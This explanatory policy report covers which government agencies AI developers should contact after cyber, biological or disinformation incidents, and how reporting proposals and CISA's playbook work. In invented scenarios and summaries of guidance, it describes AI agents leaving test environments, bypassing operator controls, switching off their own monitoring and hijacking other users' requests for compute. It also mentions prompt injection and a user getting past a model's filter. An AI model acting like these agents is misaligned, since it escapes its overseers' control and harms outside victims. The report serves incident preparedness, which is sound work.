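# Government partners for AI incident response: which cyber, biological and disinformation agencies developers should contact, and how to prepare

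## What an AI incident is and why a developer would call a government

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or behaviour of an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes harm or nearly does. One example is a thief using a chatbot to write code that breaks into a bank's computers. Another is an AI agent leaving its test environment and entering a stranger's server. An agent is a program that pursues a goal by acting on its own, for example by running code, browsing websites or sending messages. The companies that develop these systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, can close the thief's account or stop the agent, but they cannot arrest anyone, warn every bank in a country or treat the sick if the harm is a disease. Governments can, but different agencies handle different harms, so a developer that wants their help has to know which agency does what.

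Official definitions differ mainly in how many kinds of harm they count. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) gives a broad one in its 2024 policy paper *Defining AI incidents and related terms*. Its list of harms, as reproduced by the research blog beSpacific, includes injury, disrupted infrastructure, breaches of labour and intellectual property law, and environmental damage. The OECD calls a danger that has not yet caused harm a "hazard". Raunak and Cihon (2026), of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), propose a working definition in *AI Incident Management* that can be limited to harms to national security and public safety. The narrower scope is more useful for deciding whom to call in an emergency, because emergency responders could do little about some incidents the OECD counts, such as a hiring program that unlawfully rejects women.

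A near-miss is an event that did not become an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. For example, it would be a near-miss if a supposedly sealed test environment had an open internet connection for a week but no agent used it. If an agent had used the connection to bypass its operator's controls, the event would count as an incident even if no outsider was harmed, at least under the definitions in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The National Security Agency (NSA) is the American signals intelligence service, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps defend the country's networks. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the current US administration's official term for AI.

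### Target, tool and source

An AI system can be the target of an attack, the tool of a person, or itself the source of the harmful action.

When an AI system is the target, it faces the same threats as any computer system, plus a few specific to AI. An intruder may copy the model, corrupt the data it learns from, or hide instructions in a web page that the model reads and obeys (prompt injection). When the system is the tool, someone uses it to try to cause harm, which is a misuse incident. Raunak and Cihon's examples include a criminal who gets a model's help in making a biological weapon, and a state that runs hacking operations through several accounts with one AI provider. When the system is the source, it causes harm that nobody asked for. The case that most worries governments at present is the control incident, in which an AI agent takes significant actions without instruction and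 breaches the limits its operator set. These actions can include hacking, but NIST, NSA and CISA also list unauthorised payments, unauthorised messages to outsiders and the movement of physical machinery.

Raunak and Cihon group incidents in which AI is the tool with those in which it is the source, because in both the AI is the "subject" of the incident, whereas in an attack on the AI it is the "object". But the two differ in a way that matters when deciding whom to call. The police can look for the person behind a misuse incident, while a control incident often has nobody behind it but the developer and its contractors. In that case, the developer's own conduct may come into question as soon as it calls.

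The roles can also overlap. If an attacker uses prompt injection to make a company's agent break into a second company's systems, the agent is both a target and a tool. NIST, NSA and CISA count the agent's actions as instructed by the attacker, so they do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. An executive of the security firm Mitiga, in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, calls this a blind spot. His firm works in the market he is describing, but the complaint has force because the second company has the same intruder in its systems whoever gave the order. A developer may not know who gave it in the first hours, so it would be unwise to delay a warning until the incident is classified.

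American guidance covers the three roles unevenly. The standard federal guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), defines an incident by the danger to information or an information system. This definition fits an AI system under attack and the victim of an AI-assisted hacker, but the guide was not written for the company whose model the hacker used. Nelson raised this gap in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (2026), where he asked what guidance would suit incidents in which only the attacker uses AI, whether to deceive people or to run an attack campaign autonomously. The October 2026 practices cover harm caused by agents, especially during training and evaluation. Guidance on misuse is so far only planned. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road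 Map*, NIST is considering a "Part B" of its guide that would cover misuse and malfunction.

### The stages of a response

Incident response is the work of containing an incident, limiting the damage and getting back to normal. NIST, NSA and CISA divide incident management into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The agencies wrote these stages for control incidents but based them on ordinary cybersecurity practice, and the stages also fit misuse fairly well. In a hypothetical misuse case, a customer is using an AI developer's coding model to break into the control systems of waterworks.

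- **Prepare.** Long before this customer signs up, the developer has written an incident response plan, which sets out who does what, and who is told, when staff suspect an incident. It has agreed on a scale of severity, rehearsed, and opened an address to which outsiders can report trouble.
- **Detect.** Automatic monitoring flags an account that keeps requesting code to probe a long list of internet addresses. An analyst looks up the addresses and finds that they belong to waterworks.
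- **Respond.** The developer suspends the account, preserves the conversations and access logs, and searches for other accounts with the same payment details or habits.
- **Recover.** Engineers repair the filter that the customer had got around. They then replay his requests to check that the repaired filter would have caught him.
- **Report.** The developer tells the waterworks, the authorities and, in time, the public.

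Reporting belongs to the whole course of an incident, although its last place in the list suggests otherwise. *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, an article by lawyers in National Law Review, stresses this in its summary of the practices. Nelson and colleagues likewise treat notification as part of detecting, responding and recovering rather than as a separate stage. They add that recovery used to take a day or two but now often takes weeks or months. A developer that reported only after its own recovery would leave the intruder inside the waterworks for all that time, because he had already stolen the passwords and no longer needed the model.

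Control incidents add some unusual evidence to what a developer should keep. National Law Review mentions the model's weights (the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves), intermediate versions saved during training, and actions the agent attempted but its controls blocked. An investigator may need all of these to find out why an agent left its task, whereas the owner of a breached server mostly needs to know what the agent touched and when.

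### What a developer can do alone

A developer can ban an account, limit how much or for what purpose a customer may use its model, filter the model's output, or withdraw the model altogether. Such restrictions on a model already in use are called deployment corrections. The developer can also keep logs, which may be the best record of an attack that anyone has. Nelson and colleagues observe that a service provider may notice malicious activity sooner than any one of its customers because it can compare events across all of them. Similarly, in the waterworks case, the developer sees the whole list of targets in a single account, while each utility sees only one odd login.

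All of these measures stop at the edge of the developer's own service. The banned customer can go to a competitor, or download a model that runs on his own computer. For the rest, somebody needs public powers or public standing:

- **Warning other targets.** The developer can telephone the waterworks named in its logs. It knows nothing of those the intruder attacked by other means, and an unexpected message from an AI company about a hacked control system looks a good deal like a fraud itself. A national cyber agency can alert the whole sector at once, under a name that operators recognise.
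- **Compelling evidence.** The company that rents the intruder his servers may turn down a private request for records. Investigators with a court order can insist.
- **Arrest.** Only the police and prosecutors of some country can take the intruder into custody and charge him, and if he lives abroad they need the cooperation of another government.
- **Attributing an attack to a state.** A company may publish its opinion that a foreign government was responsible. Officials can check that opinion against secret intelligence and follow it with sanctions or a diplomatic protest.
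- **Running a public health response.** If the misuse concerned a pathogen, somebody would have to test patients, trace their contacts and distribute medicine, and an AI company has neither the staff nor the authority.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, says that the affected developer's own technical, legal and security teams primarily lead incident response, with government agencies joining in serious cases. This is a fair description when the problem is in the developer's own systems. It fits the waterworks case less well, because the developer leads only until about the time it suspends the account. After that, the damage and most of the work are outside the developer's systems.

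### Sharing, reporting and responding

Calling a government can mean three things. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (Frontier Model Forum, 12 May 2026) explains the difference most clearly, and the last column below applies its distinctions to the waterworks.

| Channel | Purpose | Timing | Direction | In the waterworks case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
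| Information sharing | Collective learning and prevention | Ongoing | Many-way, among companies, researchers and governments | The developer describes to its competitors how the customer got around the filter |
| Incident reporting | Awareness and oversight | After the incident, within a set period | One-way, usually from company to authority | The developer files whatever notice the law requires |
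| Incident response | Containment and repair | In real time, once someone has identified the incident | Depends on the context | The developer and a cyber agency exchange addresses and account details while the intruder is still active |

Confusing sharing with reporting causes problems. People share early and half-understood findings only if they trust that they will not be penalized, so a sharing forum that also triggers legal duties will soon receive less information. A report that lawyers prepare to meet a deadline may be complete and correct but still arrive too late to stop anything. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that setting up a mechanism to receive reports does not give a government the capacity to act on them.

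The Forum's members are the companies that would have to do the reporting, so its preference for narrow definitions and longer deadlines should be read with that in mind. Its warning about capacity still holds. Developers can test this by asking any agency on their list who reads incident reports and what those people can do the same night.

A developer that reports a near-miss only to the Frontier Model Forum informs its competitors but no public agency. The Forum would generally leave near-misses to voluntary sharing. Its member firms signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about flaws in models, threats to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. So far they have shared this information with each other, and the Forum says it is still exploring exchange with governments. In slides for a NIST workshop, the Forum added that it takes no part in mandatory incident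 reporting.

### Four kinds of government recipient

"The government" is also too large a thing to call. Four kinds of recipient matter here, and each wants something different from the caller.

A *responder* is an agency that can act on the incident itself, such as CISA for cyberattacks in the United States or a public health agency for an outbreak. It wants usable facts early, even if they are rough. A *police or intelligence service*, such as the FBI or the NSA, wants to know who did it and needs evidence that will withstand scrutiny. A *regulator* checks whether the developer obeyed the law, and tends to ask about dates, safeguards and who knew what. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a 2025 comparison of nine safety-critical industries, also discusses how reporting systems run by regulatory agencies differ from those run by non-regulatory ones.

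The fourth kind is an *agency that is itself an affected party*, meaning that the incident touched its own systems, data or work. TechRadar lists Services Australia's Medicare portal and US State Department forms among the outside systems that developers' AI agents reached in 2026. The staff who run such a portal work for the government, but they need what any victim needs, and informing them does not inform investigators elsewhere in government.

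One report does not serve all four kinds of agency, as a variation on the invented case shows. An agent in a training run breaks into a city-owned waterworks without any malicious customer involved, and the developer sends a careful voluntary report only to CAISSI, NIST's centre for advanced AI. CAISSI (called CAISI until 2026) does technical study and guidance and does not fit neatly into any of the four kinds. Its specialists now know a good deal about why the agent left its task, but the city's engineers do not know which passwords to change. CISA has no information with which to warn other waterworks, the FBI has no reason to open an investigation, and any deadline a regulator has set is still running.

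Somebody at CAISSI may forward the report as a courtesy, but the developer can't count on it. The National Law Review summary lists separate steps for notifying the parties whose systems the agent compromised, notifying CISA and law enforcement where the law requires it, and then voluntarily notifying CAISSI and the NSA. The voluntary report is supposed to focus on the agent's unsanctioned actions and the explanation for them, while the affected party's responders are supposed to get timelines and transcripts. Even a promptly forwarded report could therefore lack the page the city's engineers were waiting for.

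## The 2023 proposal to pair developers with CISA, the CDC and DHS

*Deployment corrections*, a 2023 paper by O'Brien, Ee and Williams for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy think tank, recommended that AI developers set up communication lines and write response plans with government partners before an emergency. Developers would choose these partners based on their threat models, which are written accounts of how their AI could lead to harm. A footnote gives three examples: CISA for cyber incidents, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) for biological incidents, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) for disinformation and propaganda.

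The footnote is one sentence in a paper mostly about what a developer can do to its own model. Still, matching each harm to an agency in advance is a first step toward knowing whom to call, so it is useful to examine how much these three agencies could help.

### The five classes of deployment correction

O'Brien and colleagues worry that pre-release tests will miss some dangers. Testers may not think of a particular misuse, and a model can become more capable after release, for example when users connect it to new tools or build software that lets it carry out a long plan alone. A developer therefore needs ways to restrict a model that people already depend on. The paper sorts these deployment corrections into five classes, which the table applies to the invented case of the customer who used a coding model to break into waterworks.

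| Class | What the developer does | In the waterworks case |
|---|---|---|
| User-based restrictions | Blocks certain users or groups, or admits only those on an approved list | Bans the intruder and any linked accounts |
| Access frequency limits | Caps the number of prompts, outputs, users or applications | Slows down his automated search for weak systems |
| Capability or feature restrictions | Filters outputs, limits autonomy, or shortens the text the model can handle at once | Blocks code that probes industrial control systems |
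| Use case restrictions | Forbids high-stakes uses, or cuts the model off from browsers and other tools | Stops the model from connecting to outside machines |
| Shutdown | Withdraws the model, powers off its computers, or destroys it | Withdraws the model if nothing else stops such attacks |

A developer can combine these options. An approved list is especially useful when the developer can't identify the attackers, because it can preserve access for users such as an ambulance service and cut off everyone else. Shutdown is the bluntest option. O'Brien and colleagues warn that suddenly losing a model could itself cause deaths in some industries, so they want contracts to require backup systems. They add that CISA could coordinate the switch to those backups where critical infrastructure is involved. A developer may therefore have to contact the government about the shutdown as well as the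 attack.

In-Q-Tel, a firm that invests on behalf of American intelligence agencies, gives similar advice in its *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026). Finding out why an AI system failed can take weeks, so In-Q-Tel recommends that every system have a plan, made before deployment, for containing it in the meantime.

### Where the government comes in

O'Brien and colleagues divide the work into four stages, adapted from older NIST guidance on computer security. The role of government contact differs in each stage.

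- **Preparation.** The developer sets up the lines and joint plans described above. It also considers sharing its threat models and the triggers for its deployment corrections, as long as this doesn't endanger security or trade secrets, or break competition law. The paper suggests hotlines and secure platforms as possible channels.
- **Monitoring and analysis.** Information mostly flows towards the developer. Governments are one source of intelligence about attackers' methods, and the developer uses it to update its threat models.
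- **Execution.** The developer has confirmed a serious problem and alerts the relevant agencies and industry partners immediately. The paper puts this step ahead of assessing the severity and restricting the model. CISA could help to limit the spread and secure affected infrastructure, and other agencies might join depending on the threat.
- **Recovery and follow-up.** The developer informs regulators as appropriate. If other companies' models probably have the same fault, it may need wider talks with government about a response across the industry. Public bodies might also investigate, as they do after accidents in aviation and chemical manufacturing.

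O'Brien and colleagues note that it is sometimes better to leave an attacker undisturbed, to learn who they are and what they want. Police or intelligence officers would surely have a view on that decision. But the plan doesn't have the developer contact them during the monitoring stage, while it is still analysing an alert. By the execution stage, an automatic filter may already have banned the account and tipped off the attacker.

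A response plan can also leave out the call to an outside agency. The paper illustrates how triggers work with a developer that has strong evidence someone has used its model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The prescribed response is an emergency meeting, followed by restricted access and an older model for most users, but it doesn't include calling the CDC. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that containment has failed if the user has already circulated the design, and at that point changes to the model can only prevent the next case. Developers should put the agency's number next to the trigger in their own plans, since staff in a hurry won't look for it in a footnote.

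### Testing the three names

The paper includes a hypothetical incident that is a good test of the proposal. A company raises the number of prompts that customers can send its model each hour. Agents built on the model used to stall after a few minutes, but now they can keep running, and start-ups sell them widely. Journalists then reveal that opposition forces are using such agents to destabilise the government of a small country. Separately, a worldwide network of agents is found to be gathering trade secrets about American computer chips by hacking, analysing data and sending deceptive messages tailored to their recipients. Nobody knows who is instructing these agents.

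The company responds by restoring the hourly limit for everyone except approved safety-critical customers. It informs its customers, CISA, the Frontier Model Forum and any AI regulator that exists by then.

CISA is a sensible choice for the attacks on chip firms because it can warn the rest of the industry, but the CDC has no role in responding to them. Stealing trade secrets is a crime, and CISA can't open a criminal investigation, so the company would also want to contact the FBI, which is not one of the three agencies named. If a foreign state might be behind the theft, an intelligence service such as the NSA would be useful too.

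The role of DHS is less clear. The footnote suggests it for this kind of campaign, but the company in the story doesn't call it, unless the call to CISA counts, since CISA is part of DHS. DHS also handles border control and disaster relief, so developers need a named office to contact, and it has since given up much of its disinformation work. Its job is also to protect the United States, while the target here is another country's government. The State Department could pass on a warning, or the company could write to that country's cyber agency.

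The company also doesn't call the chip firms or the small country's government, although they are the victims. So the three agencies cover about half of this incident, and the victims, who most need a warning, have to wait for someone else to give it.

Another of the paper's invented cases involves an AI system acting on its own. A user asks a model to develop a universal antiviral drug. To get more computing power, one running copy of the model intercepts customers' requests to other copies and replaces them with pieces of its own research. Complaints trigger an automatic limit in the middle of the night. By five in the morning, the security team has worked out that the strange exchanges all concern biological data and that the service has been hacked. The chief executive is asleep, so the team leader orders a shutdown on his own authority. The team also alerts the company's "incident response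 contacts in government", whom the paper does not identify.

Under the footnote, a hack suggests calling CISA, and biological data might suggest the CDC. Tests show only later that the model itself did the hacking, and the footnote lists no agency for that. Choosing an agency by type of threat works only once the developer knows what the threat is. In the first hours, the developer would do better to call every agency that fits the evidence and correct its account later.

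The paper's biggest limitation, which O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge, is that it covers only models to which the developer controls access. If the developer publishes a model's weights, or a thief copies them, the developer can no longer ban users or filter what the copies produce. Government contact would then matter more, because agencies could still warn potential victims and look for the thief, but the paper has no separate contact plan for this situation. The list of agencies, which appears in a footnote, is also plainly illustrative. All three are American, and the paper gives no reasons for preferring them to others, so a developer shouldn't copy the list into a response plan as if it were a directory.

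### Calling before any harm

A June 2024 proposal moves the call earlier, to when someone discovers that a model could do serious harm but before anyone has used it to do so. It adapts a cybersecurity practice in which researchers report software flaws privately so that the manufacturer can fix them before the public learns of them. The proposal applies this practice to dual-use capabilities, which could cause grave harm but may also help defenders, such as the ability to find unknown weaknesses in a power grid's software.

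The report goes from a *finder* to a *coordinator* to *defenders*. The finder may be the developer's own test team, a hired evaluator, a government laboratory or an independent researcher. The coordinator, ideally an office within the US government, sorts reports by subject and urgency and passes the important ones to defenders, who can act on the danger. The main defenders are working groups of federal agencies, each with a lead. Others include AI companies and firms that make DNA to order.

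| Danger | Example given in 2023 | Proposed lead in 2024 | Some other members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | CISA | CISA | Offices in the Departments of Energy and the Treasury |
| Biological weapons | CDC | Department of Health and Human Services, the CDC's parent | CDC, National Institutes of Health, Defense Threat Reduction Agency |
| Deception and political manipulation | DHS | CISA | FBI, State Department, Federal Election Commission |
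| Chemical weapons | None | DHS | Departments of Energy, State and Defense |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | None | National Nuclear Security Administration | DHS, State Department |
| AI systems acting autonomously | None | A team in the coordinator's own office | Offices in the Treasury |

The proposal calls these assignments tentative, and in its own biological example the Department of Defense shares the lead. The list still clearly improves on the footnote, because it adds the FBI and the State Department, both missing from the destabilisation case, and makes clear that no existing agency is the obvious one to handle an AI system that acts on its own.

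The proposal's cyber example shows how early reporting could help. Partway through training, a developer finds that its model can discover and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. It tells the coordinator, which passes the report to CISA. CISA confirms the result and alerts the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy. Meanwhile, the developer tightens security around the model, and federal agencies then use the model to find and repair weaknesses across several industries. When a hostile state builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve little. This outcome is optimistic because it assumes that operators of old control systems will install repairs within a year, but if the developer reported only after an attack, they would have no chance to install them beforehand.

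Congress would have to create the coordinator and give it the power to require reports. At the time, an executive order from President Biden required developers to report certain test results to the Commerce Department, but the proposal described the order as a doubtful legal basis for a permanent system. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Notice to one agency within 24 hours

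Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposed a legal duty to report incidents involving models already on the market. Ortega works at Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. Before releasing an advanced model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model poses no unacceptable danger. Any event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident, even if it harmed nobody.

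The developer would then have to notify one government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering the incident. The developer and the agency would each have designated contacts. The developer could call a 24-hour phone line or send a standard form to an address monitored around the clock. The form would cover what led up to the incident, its effects and what the developer had done in response.

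In Ortega's example, a developer finds that someone has used its model to write deceptive messages to employees of an electricity grid company. The developer phones the agency six hours later with the attacker's internet addresses and what it knows of his identity and plans. After this one call, the agency warns the grid company, checks that the attack has not yet happened, and passes the addresses to the police, which is the same help the waterworks needed.

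Ortega defends the design by comparing AI with other industries in which an accident could kill thousands of people:

- **Nuclear power.** Plants must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within 1 to 24 hours, depending on severity, and keep it informed of whether their protective measures are working. Near-misses count. In 2024 the operator of the Millstone plant in Connecticut reported that a secondary containment structure had been out of action for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown.
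- **Aviation.** Airlines must notify the National Transportation Safety Board of an accident immediately, by the fastest means available.
- **Life sciences.** Laboratories doing genetic engineering must notify the National Institutes of Health within 24 hours if an organism escapes containment.

These comparisons support the deadline well. If a nuclear operator can make a useful first report within hours, before it fully understands the fault, an AI developer probably can too. They give less support to the idea that one agency can run the whole response. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the governor of Pennsylvania announced a partial evacuation. In aviation, the Safety Board investigates accidents, but the Federal Aviation Administration writes the rules and closed American airspace on 11 September 2001. A nuclear plant also has a fixed site and known neighbours, whereas the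 victims of an AI-assisted attack may be in any industry or country. The agency that receives the report therefore has to pass it on to far more recipients.

Ortega does not name the agency, and leaves open whether it would have the technical skill to investigate and who would report an incident involving a model whose weights are public.

### One front door or several lines

The three proposals raise a practical question. Should a developer have one government number to call, or a separate line to each specialist agency?

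The best argument for one number is that developers often don't know what kind of incident they are dealing with. The team in the antiviral case had a hack, biological data and a misbehaving model, and could have reported all three to one duty officer. A central office can also connect reports. If one developer bans an account for probing waterworks and another sees similar requests the next day, neither may realise it is the same group, but an office that receives both reports might. The 2024 proposal adds that a central office can standardise the forms, and that a developer needs to build only one close relationship. This last point matters most to small companies, which can't maintain relationships with a dozen agencies.

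Contacting a specialist agency directly is faster than going through a general office, provided the developer picks the right agency. An engineer at CISA can ask which control system the intruder was probing and understand the answer, whereas a general office has to take a message and find the engineer. Important details can also be lost each time a report is handed over. If the general office is the only point of contact and is closed or overwhelmed, the report doesn't reach any of the agencies.

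That risk depends on staffing. The 2024 proposal budgets about $8 million a year for a coordinator with 15 staff, handling between 100 and 1,000 reports. Staffing one desk around the clock takes more than four people working 40-hour weeks, even before holidays and illness. The office could manage that, but it would take over a quarter of its staff away from their main job of assessing reports of capabilities. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises a similar concern about a plan for CAISI, as CAISSI was then called, to evaluate every frontier model before release. Developers could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the check would depend on the agency's capacity. An incident office without enough night staff would have much the same problem, because reports that arrived on time would still wait until morning.

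Ortega's agency would have the power to demand access to the model and its records after an incident, and to order developers to change their safeguards. This would help it learn from failures, but the fear of penalties that discourages developers from sharing information early would also discourage them from making the emergency call. For this reason, the 2024 proposal considers it an advantage that NIST is not a regulator. It would be safer to separate the people who answer the emergency line from those who later judge the company.

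A government can receive reports centrally and still leave the response to specialists, as the 2024 proposal recommends. The proposal also says that a company should remain free to call a contact at the health department directly if it sees something dangerous. This is the better arrangement, at least until some government has a central office that can reach the right specialist at any hour. A developer that finds an intruder in a waterworks should call CISA and the waterworks at once, and send the same facts to any central office that exists. The extra report takes a few minutes, while relying on an office that is closed overnight could delay the response until morning.

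The case for contacting the central office is stronger when an AI agent acts on its own, because neither the 2023 nor the 2024 list names a specialist agency for that problem. The developer therefore has nobody more expert to call about the agent itself, but would still need a direct line to CISA if the agent had broken into someone else's systems.

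## CISA's playbook for AI cyber incidents

A developer reporting a cyberattack to CISA can follow the agency's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published on 14 January 2025. It comes from the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), the part of CISA where security staff from government and industry plan their defences together. Contributors included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Axios' *Feds debut new plan for reporting AI security threats*. The playbook is voluntary and written mainly for JCDC members, but any other company can email the same information to the same address that members use.

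The playbook defines an AI cybersecurity incident, in a passage Raunak and Cihon quote, as an event that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system "without lawful authority". That means someone with no right to do so reads the system's secrets, alters it or stops it working. The definition also covers other systems the AI system enables or creates, and the information stored on any of these systems. The danger can be actual or imminent, so a company needn't wait for damage before it reports.

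### What to put in a report

CISA offers one checklist for both incidents and vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could use, whether or not anyone has done so yet. Suppose that a bank's customer service assistant runs on a developer's model, and a stranger hides text in a web page that makes the assistant send him account records. The developer's report would have nine headings:

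- **Description.** Was this an attack, an attempt or only suspicious activity? Did the developer see it directly or hear of it from the bank, and how sure is it?
- **Detection.** How the attacker got in, which internet addresses and files he used, and at what times.
- **System and network vulnerabilities.** Any known flaws that he exploited, and others that worry the developer even without evidence of an attack.
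- **Affected AI systems.** The model's name, version and task, what the developer knows about its training data, and any agent software that the bank had connected to it.
- **Victims.** The industry, the place, the number of users and the severity of the harm, plus a list of outside systems that the model could reach directly.
- **Broader impacts.** Whether the attacker moved on to other systems, what he copied, and whether suppliers, critical infrastructure or the federal government may be affected.
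- **Mitigations.** What the developer has repaired, for example by going back to an earlier version of the model.
- **Attribution.** Who the attacker might be, with a level of confidence, and which techniques he used. CISA would like these in the terms of MITRE ATT&CK and ATLAS, two public catalogues of attack methods.
- **Technical data.** The hidden text itself and the assistant's response, which together show that the attack worked.

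Few companies could answer all of this on the first night, and CISA accepts incomplete reports. The developer could start with what happened, the attacker's addresses and the name of the bank, then send the rest as it learns more.

Anyone who intercepts a report of a vulnerability that is not yet public can learn how to exploit it, so CISA asks companies to send working demonstrations of such flaws through its vulnerability disclosure page instead of the JCDC's ordinary email address. CISA also has a web form with an encrypted connection for reporting incidents. JCDC members who use the form should email their JCDC contact as well, so that somebody knows to look for the report.

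### Deciding who else may see it

Companies sometimes withhold a report because they don't know who will end up seeing it. To address this, the JCDC uses the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels for how widely a recipient may share information. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the labels. The last column shows how each label might be used in the earlier case of the customer who used a coding model to break into waterworks.

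| Label | Who may receive the information | In the waterworks case |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals in the exchange | The suspect's name, given to two CISA analysts on a call |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it | Extracts from his conversations with the model |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus the organisation's clients who need it | The type of pump controller he was probing |
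| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public | The addresses of his servers, for every water utility to block |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | A public warning about the method |

It is better to split the report and label each part separately than to mark the whole report TLP:RED, as a cautious lawyer might want. If the whole report were TLP:RED, CISA would have to ask permission before giving the server addresses to even one waterworks, which might take until morning. The labels rely on trust and have no legal force of their own, so a court can still order a company to hand over a document marked TLP:RED.

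### What CISA does with a report

CISA first sorts incoming reports by urgency. Its analysts then check the information, combine it with other sources and remove details that would identify the sender. They choose one or more actions from a list: finding and notifying victims, sharing detection methods, publishing a warning, or working with others against the attacker's servers. They may also pass the information to state and local governments, other federal agencies and foreign partners, as far as its label allows.

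Combining sources would probably help the waterworks most, because CISA could link the developer's report to one from a security company and warn utilities that neither had heard of. But CISA decides case by case whether to take any of these actions, so a developer that has sent a report shouldn't assume that anyone has called the waterworks.

### The legal protection and its expiry dates

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 allows CISA to offer companies some legal protection. The law and the agency have the same initials, and one senator has accused another of confusing the two, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

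Under the 2015 law, a company can share certain information about cyber threats despite other laws that might forbid it. If the company shares through the process run by DHS, the law also protects it from lawsuits over the sharing. Members of the public can't obtain the information through a freedom of information request, regulators can't use it in enforcement against the company, and the company keeps its trade secrets and its right to confidential legal advice. The law also protects companies from antitrust claims when they share threat information with one another.

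All this applies only to "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". An indicator is information that describes or identifies a threat, such as the address of a malicious server. A defensive measure detects or stops one. CISA points out that information about AI is protected only if it fits one of these categories. In the waterworks case, the intruder's code and server addresses clearly fit. It is less clear whether an account of how he talked the model out of refusing does, because the law was written with a focus on controls that protect computer systems, while a refusal protects other people's systems from the model's user.

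The problem is worse for control incidents. If a developer's own agent broke into the waterworks, the addresses it attacked would still be useful indicators, but an explanation of why the company didn't notice for two days probably wouldn't count as an indicator. A developer should therefore send the technical facts immediately in a separate document, without waiting for its lawyers to approve the explanation.

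Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, an information-sharing group for security companies, told Roll Call that the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires. He still wants Congress to add terms such as "distillation attacks", in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 stays in force only if Congress keeps renewing it. It expired on 30 September 2025, and the bill that reopened the federal government on 12 November revived it until 30 January 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*. After it lapsed again for a few days, President Trump signed a renewal on 3 February that lasted until the end of September and, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, applied retroactively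 from the original expiry date. Another short extension keeps the law in force until 11 December 2026.

Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked a longer renewal. He wants an amendment that would stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. House members have put a renewal through 2035 into the annual defence bill, along with a legal definition of AI. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations asked Congress on 1 November to keep the renewal in the bill.

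The lapses seem to have done less damage than the industry feared. Daniel has not seen "too much change" in sharing, though he thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged companies that had not yet started. AI developers are more likely than banks or security firms to be among those companies. They should ask their lawyers now what they could still share if the law lapsed during an incident, because they could probably still share some information.

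### The two rehearsals

The JCDC developed the playbook through two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through their response to an invented incident. The first took place in June 2024, and CISA describes it as the federal government's first tabletop exercise with the private sector on AI security incidents. More than 50 experts met for four hours at a Microsoft building in Reston, Virginia. They came from companies such as OpenAI, Nvidia and Palantir, and from the FBI, the NSA and the Departments of Defense and Justice.

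Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, hosted the second tabletop exercise in San Francisco in September 2024. It concerned an attack on the financial services industry, according to Axios. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* explains that the participants, who included companies that use AI in critical infrastructure, tried out a draft of the playbook. CISA says about 150 specialists from government, industry and other countries took part in the two exercises.

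Participants praised the exercises, but this is weak evidence because press releases usually quote favorable comments. CISA didn't say in its announcements how long participants took to share useful information, or which calls went to the wrong place. Eric Wenger of the network equipment company Cisco made a more specific claim, telling Axios that meeting officials in person helped companies trust them with confidential information. This is plausible, and a developer that joined the JCDC only after an attack would have missed the chance to meet them beforehand.

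An executive at Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said the Reston exercise simulated the compromise of a critical AI system. This was good practice for handling a break-in to a developer's model, but less useful for handling an incident in which the model itself breaks into another system.

### When the AI system is the attacker

The playbook has the same weakness. Its definition fits attacks on AI systems, so Raunak and Cihon file it under "AI Under Attack". In the waterworks case, the customer had an ordinary account, the model did what he asked, and the waterworks didn't run on the model. CISA would certainly count the break-in as a cyberattack, but it isn't an AI cybersecurity incident under the playbook's definition.

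An agent that breaks into the waterworks by itself fits the definition even less well. An agent that switches off its own monitoring has arguably damaged the integrity of an AI system, and so meets the definition. But this reading would cover only the developer's side of the incident, not the waterworks' side.

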